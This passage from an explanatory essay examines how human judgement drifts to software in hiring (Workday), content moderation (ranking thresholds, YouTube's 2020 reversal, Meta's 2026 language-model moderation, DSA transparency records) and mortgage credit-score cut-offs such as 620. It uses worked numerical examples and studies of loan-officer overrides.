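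Workday has a reasonable point that its customers vary. A customer that reads every application and ignores the grades has arguably delegated nothing, whereas one that rejects every "low" has delegated a lot, and the vendor may not know which customers do which. Lin's provisional answer was that how much employers relied on the recommendations didn't matter at that stage, because the alleged harm was having to compete on unequal terms. That accounts well for unfairness to applicants, but it doesn't establish who made the decision, because it leaves out the recruiters' behaviour, which would show whether they used the grade as advice or as a filter.

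Recent law is making both denials harder to sustain. *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday's Motion* (Maatman, Brown and Underwood) explains that in the June 2026 ruling, Lin held that under California law Workday is directly responsible for its own conduct, whether or not its customers are liable. *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims* (Mills, 2026) reports that since October 2026 Connecticut employers have been unable to defend themselves against a discrimination claim by pointing to their use of an automated tool.

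Workday told ITPro that its customers "maintain full control of their hiring process". This is formally true, since the company says every application remains available for a person to review. But a recruiter with 1,000 applications and time to open 40 has real authority over those 40 at most. To have real authority over the rest, the employer would need to know what kinds of people its settings remove, and the most direct way to find out is to open some of the removed applications.

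## Ranking what content moderators review

No filter removed the warehouse applicant in 112th place, but she lost the job because the recruiter only had time for 40 files. Content moderators, who decide which posts break a platform's rules, have far more cases than a recruiter and also too little time to review them all. The big platforms have published a fair amount about how they rank these cases.

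Unlike filtering, prioritisation formally keeps every post available for review. Moderators may open any post in the queue, and a low-ranked post can climb if it begins to spread. But moderators work from the top and stop when their shift ends. The point where they stop is called the capacity line, and because new posts keep arriving, moderators never reach most of the posts below it.

The capacity line, below which moderators don't have time to review posts, is not written down, whereas a filter is often an explicit rule, such as requiring five years' experience. The line moves whenever the number of moderators or incoming posts changes, so a budget decision can move it even if nobody discusses moderation.

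A post ranked below the cutoff for review normally stays up, so the people who see it get the same result as if a moderator had read and approved it.

### From detection to appeal

When a teenager posts a video of teenagers mocking a classmate, software may detect it at upload, or another user may report it. The software then gives the video a confidence score, which estimates how likely it is to break a rule. If the score is above a threshold, the software removes the video before a moderator sees it. Otherwise, the video joins a queue ranked by the software, and a moderator might not reach it. If the platform removes the video, the teenager who posted it can usually appeal.

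In August 2020, two Facebook directors described roughly how the company's system worked in *How We Review Content* (King and Gotimer, 2020). Software may remove a post when it is "near-certain" of a violation and otherwise ranks the post for human review. The ranking depends on how severe the harm would be, how fast the post is spreading and how likely it is to break the rules.

They give no formula, but suppose the software multiplies severity, expected views and the chance that a post breaks the rules. The bullying video has a severity of 8 out of 10, 50 expected views and a 60% chance of breaking the rules, so it scores 240. An advert for a fake cure has a severity of 2, 20,000 expected views and a 30% chance, so it scores 12,000. The advert ranks higher, which may be right, since it could mislead many people. But if the designers had left out views, the video would have ranked first,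 with a score of 4.8 against 0.6. Whoever sets the weights decides whether a serious harm to one child matters more than a small harm to thousands, though they may well see this as a technical adjustment.

King and Gotimer say people are still critical for identifying bullying, because recognising it takes so much context. Few people share posts that bully a classmate, so a ranking that gives a lot of weight to how widely a post spreads could keep moderators from reviewing some of the cases that most need them.

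### What happens when the team is halved

Suppose software flags 100,000 posts a day. It gives 30,000 of them a 98% chance of breaking the rules, 10,000 a 90% chance, 20,000 a 60% chance and 40,000 a 10% chance, and these estimates are accurate. It automatically removes any post that scores 95% or more. Moderators can review 10,000 posts a day, and we generously assume they never make a mistake. For simplicity, the software ranks their queue by likelihood alone.

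The moderators spend the day on the 90% group, where they remove 9,000 posts and clear 1,000. The other 60,000 posts stay up unread. That adds up to 1.8 million posts a month, too many for the moderators to catch up on.

Then the company cuts the team, which can now review only 5,000 posts a day. The rules on what users may post, the ranking and the threshold for automatic removal don't change. But 5,000 posts a day that a person used to judge now stay up by default, and 4,500 of them break the rules. Users complain. The company could rehire, but it is cheaper to lower the threshold to 90%.

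| Posts per day | 10,000 reviews, 95% threshold | 5,000 reviews, 95% threshold | 5,000 reviews, 90% threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removed automatically | 30,000 | 30,000 | 40,000 |
| Judged by a person | 10,000 | 5,000 | 5,000 |
| Left up unread | 60,000 | 65,000 | 55,000 |
| Harmless posts removed automatically | 600 | 600 | 1,600 |
| Violations left up unread | 16,000 | 20,500 | 13,000 |

With the lower threshold and half the staff, the platform misses fewer violations than it did with the full team. An executive who tracked only missed violations would call the cuts a success. The price is another 1,000 harmless posts removed every day, which moderators used to clear. Compared with the original arrangement, the new one is better only if a wrongful removal is less than three times as bad as a missed violation. (The full team with the lower threshold would have beaten both on missed violations,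 with 10,000.)

Nobody at the company has to ask how bad a wrongful removal is. The community standards are the only rules most users see, and they don't mention thresholds, so the company can truthfully say its standards haven't changed.

Appeals also use up review capacity. If users appeal 3% of the 40,000 automatic removals, the platform receives 1,200 appeals a day, nearly a quarter of what the smaller team can review. The platform can have moderators handle them and leave more of the queue unread, have software handle them, or offer fewer appeals. Facebook's *CSER Data Snapshots* (2020) noted that a temporary loss of reviewers that year had limited the company's ability to offer appeals.

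A platform can also set a threshold at the bottom of the queue and let software close cases that look harmless. TechRound's summary of Meta's integrity report for the first quarter of 2025 describes language models doing this when their confidence is high. In the example, the software might close the 40,000 posts with a 10% chance of breaking the rules. No outcome changes that day, because reviewers weren't reaching those posts anyway. But closed posts can no longer move up the queue, so for them prioritisation has become filtering, and 4,000 of them are violations. The share of the queue that the smaller team reviews also rises from 8% (5,000 of 60,000 posts) to 25% (5,000 of 20,000), although the team reads no more posts than before.

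### How Facebook's queue changed

Facebook at first relied on users to report posts, and for years moderators reviewed the reports in chronological order. Meta, Facebook's parent company, says that moderators spent too much of their time on reports that were trivial or clearly mistaken. Complaints about posts that merely annoyed someone could fill the queue and delay the review of dangerous posts.

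By 2020, software ranked the content that moderators reviewed. VentureBeat's *Facebook’s redoubled AI efforts won’t stop the spread of harmful content* describes how Facebook merged user reports and machine detections into a single collection, then filtered it, ranked it and removed duplicates before any moderator saw it. Ryan Barnes, a product manager, told reporters that all violations "still receive some substantial human review". Her statement is hard to reconcile with what King and Gotimer had written three months earlier, that moderators would be less likely to review low-severity reports about posts that few people were seeing. Facebook also admitted that much of the content in a Wall Street Journal investigation would have had low priority because it was unlikely to go viral.

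Meta is more open in its current explanation, last updated in November 2024, that a person won't necessarily see a user's report. If the technology can analyse the post, it automatically takes action "or not". Pressing "report" adds one more signal to a ranking, though the user may think they are asking a person to look at the post.

All of these changes had a sensible justification, nearly always that software would take the easy or unimportant cases so that people could concentrate on the hard ones. Moderators probably did make better use of their time, but they also went from choosing among users' reports to judging what software had put in front of them.

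### YouTube's reversal in 2020

The Covid-19 pandemic created something close to an experiment when platforms sent many of their moderators home in March 2020, because review capacity fell within weeks for reasons unrelated to what people were posting. According to its blog, as quoted by MyJoyOnline, YouTube could either limit enforcement to what the remaining reviewers could handle or "cast a wider net" and accept that software would remove some harmless videos. These options correspond to the second and third columns of the table above. YouTube openly chose the wider net, and in *Responsible policy enforcement during Covid-19* (2020) it acknowledged that it had removed more videos than in any previous quarter.

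Tubefilter (2020) reported the number of removals before and during YouTube's shift away from human moderators, and TheWrap's *YouTube Removes Twice as Much Content After Shift Away From Human Moderators* gives figures on appeals. Google (2022) published comparable figures that provide a rough baseline.

| | Jan–Mar 2020 | Apr–Jun 2020 | Jul–Sep 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Videos removed | 6.1 million | 11.4 million | 5.6 million |
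| Appeals | 166,000 | 325,000 | 271,000 |
| Videos reinstated | about 40,000 | 161,000 | 29,000 |
| Share of removals appealed | 2.7% | 2.9% | 4.8% |
| Share of appeals that succeeded | about 24% | about 50% | about 11% |

The share of appeals that succeeded doubled when software took over, which is good evidence that removals became less accurate but much weaker evidence of how many were wrong. YouTube reinstated 1.4% of the videos it removed in the second quarter, but creators didn't appeal 97% of removals. If those removals were wrong as often as the ones creators appealed, YouTube removed more than five million harmless videos. That is surely too high, since people who know they broke the rules have less reason to appeal. The true figure is somewhere between the number reinstated and five million, and YouTube could have estimated it by having people review a random sample of removals.

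The number of appeals was a poor warning sign for the same reason. Creators appealed almost the same share of removals as before, even though their appeals were twice as likely to be right.

In September 2020 YouTube brought more reviewers back. Neal Mohan, then its chief product officer, told the Financial Times that machines "couldn’t be as precise as humans" and that the company had knowingly erred on the side of protecting users (reported by MyJoyOnline). By 2022 only about one appeal in nine succeeded. The returning reviewers are probably part of the reason, though the software also had two years to improve.

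YouTube could reverse course within two quarters partly because it had sent its reviewers home without dismissing them. It also helped that executives had deliberately chosen over-enforcement and watched the appeals come in, so they knew what they had given up and which setting they wanted to change back.

Facebook's experience was less clear-cut. It also sent reviewers home in March and relied more on software, and by August it had brought many of them back online, according to Rosen (2020), in *Community Standards Enforcement Report, August 2020*. In November, still short of staff, it reserved human review for the most sensitive posts, such as those about suicide and child nudity (*Community Standards Enforcement Report, November 2020*, 2020). But King and Gotimer had announced in August that, "moving forward", software would take the first look at more content of every kind. They said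 the pandemic made automation more important and gave no date for reversing the change.

The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, argued in April 2020 that the automated moderation used during the pandemic must be temporary. York and McSherry (2026), writing for the same group, acknowledge in their title, *Automated Moderation Is Here to Stay*, that it will remain.

### Meta's move to language models

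Older moderation tools were mostly classifiers, programs trained to recognise particular kinds of violation, and they struggled with satire and new slang. A large language model can read a post and apply the written policy to it, which is much closer to a moderator's job. So the models could take over the middle of the queue, where people had made the decisions because the classifiers were too unsure to act.

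In March 2026, Meta (2026) announced that it would deploy such systems over the next few years, each after it had consistently outperformed existing methods, and would rely less on outside contractors. In early tests, the systems caught twice as much adult sexual solicitation as the review teams, with over 60% fewer mistakes. They also stopped 5,000 scam attempts a day that no team had caught, and they worked in languages spoken by 98% of people online. Meta said its Community Standards "aren't changing" and that people would keep a key role in the most critical decisions, such as appeals over disabled accounts.

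By June, language models had replaced about half of all human review requests at Meta, according to a Financial Times report summarised in heise online's *Meta increasingly relies on AI moderation instead of human reviewers* (2026). Meta planned to exceed 90% by the end of the year, but only for specific content formats, according to The News International's *Why Meta plans to replace 90% of content moderation with AI* (2026). The Financial Times's sources said the change would save billions of dollars a year and help pay for Meta's investments in AI. Meta denied that cost was the reason.

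These percentages are shares of the work that used to reach people, which was already a small part of the total. If the platform in the example handed half of its human reviews to a language model, people would judge 5,000 of the 100,000 flagged posts. If it handed over 90% of all its human reviews, they would judge 1,000. Unlike in a simple staff cut, a model would read the posts that people no longer review. It could also read the 60,000 that nobody read before, where it would not be replacing human judgement.

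Automation also spares people some horrible work. *Meta Insiders Concerned Over A.I. Content Moderation Push* (Heer, 2026) quotes the journalist Charles Arthur's complaint that critics object both when moderators are traumatised and when software replaces them. Heer thinks both kinds of moderation have serious problems, which come from Meta's decision to build platforms this big.

Some Meta employees say the rollout went too fast. One insider told the Financial Times that the models still remove or hide harmless posts and that there isn't enough oversight, according to The Decoder's *Meta employees warn AI moderation rollout is too fast*. Others complained that Meta had too few ways to measure the models' performance, which Meta rejects. In November, employees told the Guardian about "skeleton teams", some of which had lost half or two-thirds of their people. They said the systems handle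 nuance badly, especially in languages other than English. One employee tried to contact certain teams about a problem and found they no longer existed, according to Harrison Dupré's *Meta’s Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken* (2026).

Users' complaints are mostly about appeals. *Meta's AI moderation is wrongly banning accounts* (Constantin, 2026) mentions a petition by more than 60,000 users for explanations and human review of appeals, and describes two individual cases. Camille Hanson, who ran an English-teaching business with nearly a million followers, learned in March that Meta had flagged her accounts for deletion over alleged fraud. She appealed, and a week later Meta refused, telling her, "You cannot request another review of this decision." Athenia Rodney lost a Juneteenth group's accounts over alleged child exploitation material after hackers had seized them. She got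 them back only when the New York Times stepped in.

These cases don't show that language models are worse than the people they replaced. Meta's spokesman said the company's older tools had banned all five accounts the Times asked about. A count by the monitoring group Repro Uncensored is also weak evidence. The group recorded 210 account takedowns in 2025 and 657 in the first half of 2026, according to bdnews24.com's *Meta insiders warn AI moderation push risks sweeping political consequences* (2026). The monthly rate rose sixfold, but the total is tiny for a company of Meta's size, the new systems arrived only in March, and more people may have heard of the group.

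Meta says its new systems find 10% more violations than people do and make 13% fewer mistakes when enforcing the rules. There is no strong reason to doubt that a current language model could do this, because moderators work quickly, get tired and often judge posts from places they don't know. If the figures hold for the posts that people used to review, the average user is better off.

An average can hide a lot, though. A system could do much better on English-language scams and worse on Turkish political jokes and still come out 13% ahead. If the figure is a rate per decision, the total can also go up, since a model that judges twice as many posts with 13% fewer mistakes on each will make 74% more mistakes overall. (Many of those posts would otherwise have stayed up unread, so this could still be an improvement.)

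The figure also doesn't show how many mistakes are later corrected. Suppose moderators wrongly remove 1,000 posts and appeals restore half, leaving 500 wrongly removed. A system that makes 13% fewer mistakes wrongly removes 870, but if appeals now restore only 30% of those, 609 stay down. Appeals would have to restore at least 43% to bring that number below 500. Meta's figures and the employees' accounts are therefore compatible, because Meta describes how often the systems err and the employees largely describe how hard it has become to fix an error.

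### Does an announced change count as drift?

Authority drift happens without anyone deciding to delegate, but Meta announced its decision in a press release. It explained what it was handing to software and roughly why, and it reportedly had a target for the end of the year. This appears to be delegation by people who were entitled to delegate. YouTube was even more explicit in 2020, when it named the two kinds of error and chose between them.

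Users' and moderators' lack of consent may make the change unfair without making it drift, because they didn't hold the formal authority. Meta's leaders, like the rule-setting manager at the hiring agency, have arguably gained control. A model that applies one written policy the same way a billion times may follow their wishes more closely than thousands of contractors did.

Still, the change Meta announced in who applies its standards may also have changed what they effectively prohibit. In practice, "bullying" means whatever reviewers remove as bullying. If a language model applies the word slightly more broadly than moderators did, the effective rule changes for everyone on the platform without a change to the text or a decision by any executive. According to heise online, Meta trained the models partly on moderators' past decisions in appeals, which should keep the models' decisions close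 to the moderators' at first. But moderators now make fewer new decisions to train later models on, so those models could diverge from human judgement as slang and politics change.

Human review of appeals could also decline gradually. Meta promised that people would keep "a key role" in appeals over disabled accounts, but it could keep that promise whether people read all of those appeals or very few. If the teams that handle them shrink, people will read a smaller share without Meta breaking or revising its promise.

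The 2026 change is best described as an open delegation with some drift. The two can be told apart by asking, for each kind of decision, whether anyone at Meta knowingly agreed that software should make it. For scam adverts, someone clearly did. The decision on whether a harsh joke in Portuguese stays up may have passed to software only because the joke fell into a content type that had reached its target.

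The steps that led up to 2026 fit the definition of drift better. Ranking, the merged queue, automation-first review and the clearing of harmless-looking posts all came with assurances that people would concentrate on the important cases. None of those steps was a decision to leave most of the judging to software, but together they left people so little of it that automating half of the remainder looked like another efficiency gain.

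### What European records show

Under the European Union's Digital Services Act, an online platform that removes or restricts a post must give the user a statement of reasons and send that statement to a public database. The database covers moderation on a larger scale than any other public source. Each statement records whether software detected the post and whether the decision was fully automated, partially automated or not automated.

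On 2 September 2026, the front page of the European Commission's *DSA Transparency Database* showed 3.8 billion statements from 367 platforms over the previous 180 days. Of the decisions, 43% were fully automated, or about nine million a day. The total includes online shops as well as social media, and unsafe or prohibited products are among the most common violations. The other 57% includes partially automated decisions, so people didn't necessarily make all of them.

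The database has a bigger gap for studying prioritisation. Platforms file a statement only when they restrict something, so the database omits posts that ranked too low for anyone to review and stayed up.

*Trading nuance for scale* (Papaevangelou and Votta, 2025), the most detailed early study of automation in the database, analysed 439 million statements that eight large platforms submitted between September 2023 and January 2024. It found that software enforced the vast majority of decisions. Over half of the statements came from TikTok, which automates heavily, so the overall result partly reflects one company's practices. Platforms applied 99% of decisions uniformly across Europe. Decisions involving people tended to be slower and more specific to one country. TikTok's median delay in France, for example, was over 30 days. This doesn't prove that people caused the delay, since harder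 cases are more likely to go to them.

A platform can also employ many moderators and still automate most of its decisions. TikTok reported 5,827 moderators, more than any of the others, but Papaevangelou and Votta suggest that it may use software for most decisions and people for the difficult ones, a division of work that a ranked queue would produce.

The records have a serious flaw: platforms describe their own decisions, and do so inconsistently. X, formerly Twitter, told the database that people made all its decisions, on the day of detection, while its own transparency reports described automated tools. *A Year of the DSA Transparency Database* (Shahi, Tessa and colleagues, 2025) examined 1.58 billion statements from around the 2024 European elections. X still reported no delay on any of its decisions, and platforms used such generic categories that it was usually impossible to tell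 whether a spike in removals was related to the vote.

In July 2025 the Commission introduced standard templates for the platforms' separate transparency reports, which made it possible to compare them with the database using software. Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci (2026) did this for the second half of 2025 in *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms*, using 630 million statements. Facebook and Instagram reported extensive automated moderation in their transparency reports but didn't label a single decision in the database as fully automated. X still labelled nearly all its decisions as manual, although it made them almost instantly. TikTok labelled 91% of its decisions as fully automated. YouTube reported 30 million removals and restrictions made on its own initiative under its terms of service, excluding adverts, but the database contained 170,000 of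 them.

Platforms also had to report how accurate their software was. Facebook reported an accuracy of 100%, a precision of 96% (the share of removals that were right) and a recall of 52% (the share of violations that the software caught). Software can miss many violations and still have an accuracy near 100% if almost all posts are harmless. For example, suppose 100 out of a million posts break the rules, and the software removes 54 posts, 52 of them correctly. It has missed 48 violations and wrongly removed 2 posts. That is 50 mistakes in a million, so its accuracy is 99.995%, which rounds to 100%.

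### What "fully automated" means

Facebook and Instagram may not have been lying in either place. If a moderator watches a video and removes it, and software then finds and removes 10,000 copies, one platform could report 10,000 fully automated decisions, since nobody looked at the copies. Another could report none, since a person judged the video and the software only carried out that judgement. Both counts are defensible, but the first puts the automated share at nearly 100% and the second at zero.

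Matching of this kind might explain Pinterest's entries. Trujillo and colleagues found that Pinterest labelled 99% of its decisions as partially automated, with no automated detection, while its transparency report described very high levels of fully automated moderation.

Many other steps raise the same question. One person chose the threshold, another wrote the policy, and thousands of moderators made the decisions used to train the software. If any human contribution makes a decision only "partially" automated, no decision is fully automated, but if only the last step counts, a moderator who clicks "confirm" on a batch of 500 posts has made 500 human decisions.

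Simple arithmetic can at least reveal implausible labels. Between September 2023 and January 2024, Facebook and Instagram submitted 107 million statements, and their transparency reports listed 1,362 moderators, whom the two platforms share. If these moderators had looked at every post behind those statements, each would have handled about 640 a day, seven days a week, in addition to the posts they left up. The list may omit some reviewers outside Europe, so this isn't proof, but it suggests that many decisions labeled "not fully automated" were made without a person seeing the post.

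A more informative record would show whether a person looked at the post before the platform acted, and whether that person could have decided otherwise. Without that information, the database may not show the largest recent change in how moderation works. Facebook and Instagram labelled none of their decisions as fully automated in late 2025, when people still handled most review requests. If Meta labels its decisions the same way now, the share labelled fully automated in 2026 will again be zero.

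## Credit scores as default decisions

A post that no moderator reviews stays up by default. A loan officer usually opens the file, but software has often already filled in a recommendation, which stands unless the officer changes it. Lenders have used such recommendations for decades and have records of who repaid, so researchers can test what the officer's judgment adds to the software's.

### Why people accept the preselected option

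Accepting a default takes less effort than departing from it. A loan officer can approve a recommended loan with one click, whereas refusing it may mean phoning the applicant, collecting documents and writing a memo. People also tend to read a preselected option as advice from someone who knows better. And an officer has to justify departing from the recommendation but not following it. If a loan fails, colleagues will blame the system if the officer followed its recommendation, but they will blame the officer if it was an override.

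Jon Jachimowicz and three colleagues combined 58 studies of defaults, with 73,675 participants. Preselecting an option shifted choices by 0.63 to 0.68 standard deviations on average, which Columbia Business School equates to a 27% shift when there are two options. If people would split evenly without a default, about 63% would pick an option when it is the default, and about 37% would pick it when the other option is the default.

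The effect varies a lot, though. *The Limits of Defaults* (White, 2021) cites a well-known study of organ donation in which 82% of participants agreed to donate when that was the default and 42% when the default was not to donate. But 79% agreed when nothing was preselected, so nearly all of the gap came from the default of not donating. In the paper's own experiments, preselecting the desired option helped more when people had to decide quickly, and made little or no difference when they had longer.

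These studies mostly examine people choosing for themselves, so the 27-point figure isn't an estimate for trained loan officers. The finding about time probably applies to them in direction, though not necessarily in size. If a lender doubles each officer's caseload, officers will likely accept more of the software's recommendations, even if no one tells them to defer to it.

### From a score to a decision

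Suppose a woman with a credit score of 619 applies for a mortgage. The score is an estimate of risk. It might mean that about 8 in 100 borrowers like her will default, but it doesn't determine whether the lender should approve her.

Someone has to choose the cut-off score at which applicants get different treatment, and that choice requires information the score doesn't contain. If a repaid loan earns the lender $5,000 and a failed one costs it $45,000, lending breaks even when 10% of borrowers default. One lender might set its cut-off at that default rate, and another with less money to lend might choose a stricter one.

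A cut-off score becomes a recommendation when software applies it to an applicant's file and displays a result such as "refer to an underwriter". If the loan officer has no time to look further or no permission to depart from the recommendation, it is in effect the decision. A lender could go through all of these steps without changing its scoring model.

### How 620 entered mortgage lending

The American firm Fair Isaac began selling scoring systems to finance companies in the late 1950s, at first as printed cards on which staff added up points. Data & Society's *What Lenders See* describes the sociologist Martha Poon's view that engineers invented scoring to automate a process, which she distinguishes from predicting how individuals will behave. The firm's later FICO score runs from 300 to 850. Credit bureaus calculate it from records of borrowing and repayment, without using income or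 occupation.

Poon (2009), in *From New Deal institutions to capital markets*, traces how the score came to be used in mortgage lending. Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, two companies that the US government set up to keep money flowing into home loans, buy mortgages from lenders and can therefore set conditions on how lenders choose borrowers. Until the mid-1990s they set these conditions in thick guidebooks, which lenders interpreted differently. Some brokers also "cleansed" applicants' credit reports by hand. Freddie Mac wanted credit data that brokers couldn't alter, and a ready-made score from the bureaus met that need. Freddie Mac could have fed the raw bureau data into its own statistical system instead, and according to Poon, even the makers of the score never learned why it didn't.

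In July 1995 Freddie Mac sent lenders a letter setting out three levels of review based on credit score (quoted in Bubb and Kaufman, 2011, *Securitization and Moral Hazard*). For scores above 660, lenders were to do a "basic" review. For scores between 620 and 660, they had to examine the borrower's whole credit history. For scores below 620, they had to do a "particularly detailed" review and treat the score as a strong sign of unwillingness to repay, unless there were extenuating circumstances. So at first the score determined how closely a person reviewed the application, and the riskiest applicants were supposed to get the most human attention. Fannie Mae adopted similar tiers and told lenders in 1997 that it set no minimum score.

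Both companies then built the cut-offs into the programs that most lenders came to use, Freddie Mac's Loan Prospector and Fannie Mae's Desktop Underwriter. The programs calculated risk as a smooth function of the score but added special rules at points such as 620, which made "approve" noticeably more likely for a borrower at 620 than for a similar one at 619. Neither program ever recommended rejection. "Approve" usually ended the process, while "refer" meant that the lender could start manual underwriting, with extra documents and perhaps an interview.

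A referral therefore called for the lender's judgement, which cost money that the lender could save by turning the applicant down. Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac repeatedly told lenders that 620 was not an absolute threshold, which suggests that some lenders were treating it as one. Poon writes that Freddie Mac intended 660 as a soft minimum, but it soon became the accepted boundary of "prime" lending. The rating agency Standard & Poor's spread the use of scores further by checking other companies' underwriting programs against them. The share of mortgages with a score in their underwriting data rose from half of prime and 30% of non-prime mortgages in 1998 to virtually all of both by 2003.

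The score's graded scale also let lenders accept almost anyone and charge more for higher risk, whereas underwriters following the old guidelines could only accept or reject a borrower. Poon argues that this change made the large subprime market possible. Freddie Mac had adopted the score to keep risky loans out of its own market, but other companies used it to build a market for those loans. Bhide (2017) adds that US rules strongly encouraged lenders to rely on scores.

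From 2008, Fannie Mae required a minimum credit score, with exceptions for some manually underwritten loans. In 2025, it dropped the minimum for loans that go through Desktop Underwriter, in *Selling Guide Announcement (SEL-2025-09)* (2025). The old minimum was 620, and the program now relies on its own "comprehensive analysis of risk factors", according to Orrick's *Fannie Mae updates Selling Guide, removes minimum credit score* (2025). Lenders use Desktop Underwriter for most of their loans, and Freddie Mac had made a similar change earlier that year, according to WTOP's *Fannie Mae Drops Minimum FICO Score Requirement* (2025).

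This may well help the woman with 619, since the program can weigh her savings and income against her score. But under the old rule she knew she needed one more point, and anyone could have checked whether a lender applied the rule correctly, whereas the new cut-off is inside the program. Over thirty years, 620 changed from a reason for a person to review an application more closely to a minimum score, and then software made it unnecessary.

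### Loans on either side of 620

Nobody recorded how carefully lenders checked each application, but default rates give an indirect measure. If lenders checked everyone equally carefully, borrowers with a credit score of 621 should default very slightly less often than borrowers with a score of 619.

In *Did Securitization Lead to Lax Screening?*, Keys, Mukherjee and colleagues (2010) compared subprime mortgages just above and just below a credit score of 620. They used more than a million home-purchase loans from 2001 to 2006 that lenders had sold on to investors. People can't easily move their score by two points, so borrowers on either side of the line should be nearly identical. Among loans with little or no proof of income, about twice as many were just above 620 as just below, and those just above defaulted more often within two years. The difference was 10–25% of the 5% average default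 rate, or roughly half a percentage point to one point.

Keys and colleagues attribute this to incentives. Investors preferred loans above 620 and bought them on the basis of "hard" information such as the score. A lender who expected to sell a loan therefore had little reason to gather "soft" information, such as whether the borrower's income was likely to last. Loans with full documentation fit this explanation. Their cut-off was 600, and there were again twice as many loans above it, but defaults did not differ significantly. A careful officer had less left to discover about these borrowers because their documents were already on file.

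Bubb and Kaufman offer a different explanation, which is that lenders checked less above 620 because Freddie Mac's letter and the software had told them to. They show that this can be a sensible policy even if no lender ever sells a loan. Suppose that a fraction $x$ of borrowers with a given score repay and the rest lose the lender the whole loan. An extra check costs $c$ (as a share of the loan) and catches a future defaulter with probability $s$. The check is worth making when

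$$(1-x)\,s > c, \qquad \text{that is, when } x < 1 - \frac{c}{s}.$$

If a check costs 0.5% of the loan and catches one defaulter in ten, the lender should check everyone whose risk of default is above 5%. Just on the risky side of that line, checking brings the default rate down to about 4.5%. Just on the safe side nobody checks, so the rate is 5%. Defaults therefore jump by about a tenth as scores *improve*, much as in the real data. (These numbers don't produce anything like a doubling in the number of loans. For that, many applicants below the line must have given up or failed the extra review.)

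The two explanations imply different patterns of loan sales. If the incentive to sell caused the jump, lenders should have sold a larger share of their loans just above 620. In data that included loans lenders had kept, Bubb and Kaufman found jumps in the number of loans and in defaults at both 620 and 660, but none in the share sold. The cut-offs also persisted in 2008 and 2009, after private buyers had left the market.

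Keys and colleagues replied that this analysis mixed two separate markets (loans for Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, and loans for private buyers) and that only private buyers followed the 620 rule. Bubb and Kaufman answered that at least 18% of the loans in their main sample for 2003–2007 had belonged to both kinds of buyer at different times, so the markets weren't separate. *Lender Screening and the Role of Securitization* (Keys, Seru and Vig, 2012) later included loans that banks had kept and still found that securitisation affected screening of low-documentation subprime loans.

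Bubb and Kaufman probably have the better explanation of the jump at 620, because Freddie Mac asked in its letter for the same behaviour that appears in the data. That doesn't rule out a more general effect of selling loans. On either account, people looked less carefully at applicants who scored 620 or above. If selling loans was the cause, the lenders who relaxed their screening didn't bear the cost. On Bubb and Kaufman's account, Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac were rationing human attention, and they could have moved the cut-off if too many bad loans got through. Neither result shows that human screening declined overall, since the cut-off may have led lenders to examine applicants below it more closely than before.

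Separate evidence suggests that a model's accuracy can depend on people continuing to check borrowers. In *The Failure of Models That Predict Failure*, Rajan, Seru and Vig fitted a statistical model to subprime loans from a period when lenders sold fewer of them. When applied to a later period, the model predicted too few defaults among borrowers for whom soft information mattered most. A lender that stops gathering soft information because its model has a good record may be relying on results that its own officers helped to produce.

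### Counting overrides

Banks call it a low-side override when an officer treats an applicant more favourably than the algorithm would, and a high-side override when the officer treats the applicant less favourably, according to Asurity's *Five Ways to Manage Exceptions and Overrides for Risk Mitigation* (2023). The FDIC (2024), a US bank regulator, tells its examiners to expect managers to review reports on how overrides perform. The Central Bank of Bahrain requires banks to identify who may approve overrides.

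Many lenders also limit how often officers may override. A contributor to the forum thread *pricing and uw exception management for fl purpose* describes a bank that switched to automated underwriting and allowed 15% low-side and 10% high-side overrides for a six-month trial, then cut the limits to 10% and 5%. An answer on the trade site BankersOnline mentions that bankers believe examiners look for discrimination once overrides exceed 10%, though no written procedure contains that figure. These are anecdotes, but a rumoured limit could influence a cautious bank almost as much as a real one.

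Lenders have good reasons to monitor overrides. An officer who makes exceptions for friends, or for applicants of one race, will do it through overrides, and a lender that doesn't record them won't find out. Monitoring becomes a problem when the lender counts every override as a fault.

Suppose an officer approves 100 applicants to whom the model gives a 12% chance of default, and only eight default. That is a third fewer than the model predicted, and given the 10% break-even rate in the earlier example, her loans made $100,000. But if the lender's ordinary loans default at 4%, a report that compares her overrides with those loans will show hers defaulting twice as often. The fair comparison is with the 12% that the model predicted. High-side overrides are even harder to defend, because nobody learns whether an applicant she refused would have repaid.

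A loan officer who wants to avoid trouble at work has an incentive to agree with the software. A cap on overrides adds to this incentive because good and bad overrides count equally against it. Over time the override rate will fall, and managers may take that as evidence that the model has improved.

### When loan officers improve on the software

In *Machine + Man*, Costello, Down and Mehta (2019) tested the effect of making credit recommendations easier to override. They worked with Credit2B, a company that scores business customers for firms that sell goods on credit. All 428 firms in the study saw a score and a recommended credit limit for each customer. At the end of November 2018, a randomly chosen half also got a slider for raising or lowering the limit.

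Some firms had required staff to follow the recommendation strictly, while others had required a senior manager's approval to depart from it. Most firms also needed the credit report as paperwork for each loan. Moving the slider changed the limit in the report, so the paperwork now matched the limit staff chose. This removed part of the burden of justifying a departure, although the slider gave nobody any new information about the customer.

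Over the following months, firms with the slider increased their departures from the recommended limits by 18% more than the other firms, without lending more in total. Late payments by their customers fell by 13% more. The improvement was concentrated among private companies with no social media accounts, about which the model had little data. The slider made no detectable difference for public companies or for private ones on social media. Payment got worse among customers that many suppliers were competing for. Orders grew by 68% more at firms with the slider, so staff may have accepted extra risk to win sales, although 68% is a surprisingly large effect for such a short period.

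Private knowledge may not explain the gains. Staff made larger adjustments for newer customers, whom they had known for less time. Costello and colleagues reply that suppliers research new customers carefully. The slider may instead have helped by making people pay attention to credit limits. The system didn't record slider movements, so the researchers had to infer them from the amounts lent.

In *Rise of the Machines*, a randomised experiment on car loans by Jansen, Nguyen and Shams, loans underwritten by an algorithm earned 10.2% more profit and had 6.8% lower default rates than loans underwritten by people. People and the algorithm did about equally well on simple, low-risk loans, but people fell behind as loans became riskier and more complex. This casts doubt on the usual assurance that software will take the easy cases and leave the hard ones to human judgement.

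The two experiments are compatible if cases can be hard in different ways. Software has an advantage when a file contains many facts that are difficult to combine. Liu found the same in small-business lending, where a machine learning model substantially outperformed loan officers at processing the recorded information. Other files are hard because an important fact is missing, and a person who knows the customer may have it. A lender that sends every case with a middling score to people will send them both kinds of hard case.

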